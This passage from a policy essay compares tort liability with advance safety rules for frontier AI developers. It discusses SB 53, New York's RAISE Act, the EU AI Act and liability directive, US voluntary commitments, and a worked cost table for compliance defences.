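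Legislatures could counter the incentive by penalizing ignorance. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that loses a lawsuit and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if they had not hired evaluators, or if their company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster. He doubts that these changes would be enough. They all depend on a successful lawsuit, so a developer that expects no accident would ignore them along with the rest of its liability.

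He also describes how liability could make a developer more reckless. A company that has caused more harm than it can pay for may wait years for a judgment. Another accident would cost it nothing more, but a profitable new model might save it, so it would have a reason to release the next model quickly.

Ramakrishnan has changed his mind about how far to rely on tort law. In a 2024 newspaper article he called it the best way to regulate AI and said detailed rules might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks and to give outsiders the power to check.

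### The case against relying on rules

Weil objects to rules set in advance because the people writing them would know less than the people they regulate. Some rules would be too strict, others too lax, and a few might make things worse. He accepts that certain precautions are clearly worth requiring, but thinks developers are "very likely" to take those anyway if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. An overconfident developer, however, does not expect to pay, so a rule could make it take even an obvious precaution that it would otherwise skip.

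Weil has a stronger argument about precautions that nobody has invented yet. A regulator can require companies to adopt an established practice, but it can't easily order them to discover a better one. According to Weil, no set of rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability would make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so a developer could follow every rule and still release something disastrous.

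But a rule need not specify how to make a model safe. It can require the developer to let outsiders test the model, or to wait until it can show that the danger is low. Officials would still make mistakes, holding back many useful models if they blocked every one they did not understand, or missing new dangers if they approved whatever passed the known tests. A mistaken delay is usually easier to reverse than a catastrophe, which is an argument for caution when the possible harm is very large.

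Rules may also fall behind the technology. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that a court can judge each accident by what a careful developer would have done at the time, whereas a regulator has to keep updating its requirements. They also think companies would find it harder to influence judges and juries in many states than a single agency, although industries have often persuaded legislatures to limit liability.

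Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators would find it about as hard as insurers do to decide which safeguards to require. They favour starting with reports of risks and incidents, because those would show which safeguards work. They argue that, in cybersecurity, governments spent two decades expecting insurers to gather this information instead of requiring companies to report attacks.

### Laws and proposals in December 2026

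California's SB 53 follows this approach. Since January 2026 it has required the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow those plans, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. The risks it covers include a model acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it.

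The law mostly leaves each developer to decide how much safety is enough, so a developer that underestimates the risk can publish a plan based on that mistake. The penalty for each violation is limited to $1 million, which is 0.01% of a year's sales for a company with $10 billion in revenue. That may be enough to make a company file a report, which costs little, but not to make it carry out an expensive promise.

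New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, creates an oversight office, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which was the closest the bill came to a power to stop a launch.

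The European Union has stronger powers under its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million. At that maximum, the expected fine would exceed the $150 million cost of compliance in the example if the chance of a fine were above 50%. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

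The EU is also extending liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people do not have to prove carelessness, and a court can presume that a product was defective if the company withholds relevant evidence. This presumption makes it riskier for a company to hide test results, but has little effect if the company never ran the tests. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

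The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The companies most likely to keep these commitments are probably those that already take the danger seriously.

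Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed binding rules in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His proposal is the only American measure described here that would let officials overrule a developer that sincerely believed its model was safe.

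Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Established companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and Anthropic would have considerable influence over rules that few outsiders understand. But a wait of 60 to 90 days would hold back the leading developers most, since they have the much stronger models. The criticism is a better reason to keep developers from writing the technical standards than to have no standards.

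### Combining rules with liability

Rules and liability can work together in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens when a company follows the rules and still causes harm. American courts normally treat the rules as a minimum. According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, breaking a safety standard is negligence in itself, but meeting one is only evidence of reasonable care.

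A legislature could instead make compliance a full defence, so that a company that followed the rules could not be sued for the harm. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court gave much of this protection to makers of medical devices that had passed the most thorough federal review. The AI policy writer Dean Ball suggests a similar arrangement in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, in which AI developers would accept a central regulator, or follow industry standards, in return for protection from lawsuits.

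The worked example shows what a full defence could cost. Suppose regulators, not knowing the best level of care, require $100 million instead of $150 million, and every company obeys.

| Counted share (m) | Cost to society: strict liability alone | Cost to society: rule as a minimum, with strict liability | Cost to society: rule as a full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $200 million | $235 million |
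| 0.5 | $215 million | $215 million | $235 million |
| 0.1 | $535 million | $235 million | $235 million |

If the rule is only a minimum, the overconfident company takes much more care and the accurate one still has a reason to spend $150 million. If complying with the rule is a full defence against liability, every company stops at $100 million. The defence would do no harm in this example if the regulator had required the right amount. It is therefore most dangerous when regulators are still learning, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that it could freeze safety practices at an early stage.

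The defence would give developers more certainty, and it could keep them from withholding useful models out of fear of lawsuits. It might also persuade them to accept a strict regulator. In one version of Ball's proposal, a company could ignore the industry standards and accept ordinary liability instead. That would let a start-up use a better method, but it would also appeal to a developer that was wrongly sure it would never cause an accident. Ball himself thinks liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs.

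Compliance with a rule is good evidence of care only if complying depends on how careful the developer was. Publishing a safety plan under SB 53 shows that a developer has a plan, but gives a court little evidence of whether the plan was good enough. A developer that passed a demanding outside test would have a much better argument that it took care.

The usual combination of a minimum safety standard and liability depends on the threat of lawsuits changing how companies behave. In Shavell's model, a regulator can relax its standard only where that threat will lead the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If a catastrophe would cost more than any developer could pay, or if a developer's managers are sure it will not happen, the regulator should set the standard as if nobody could sue.
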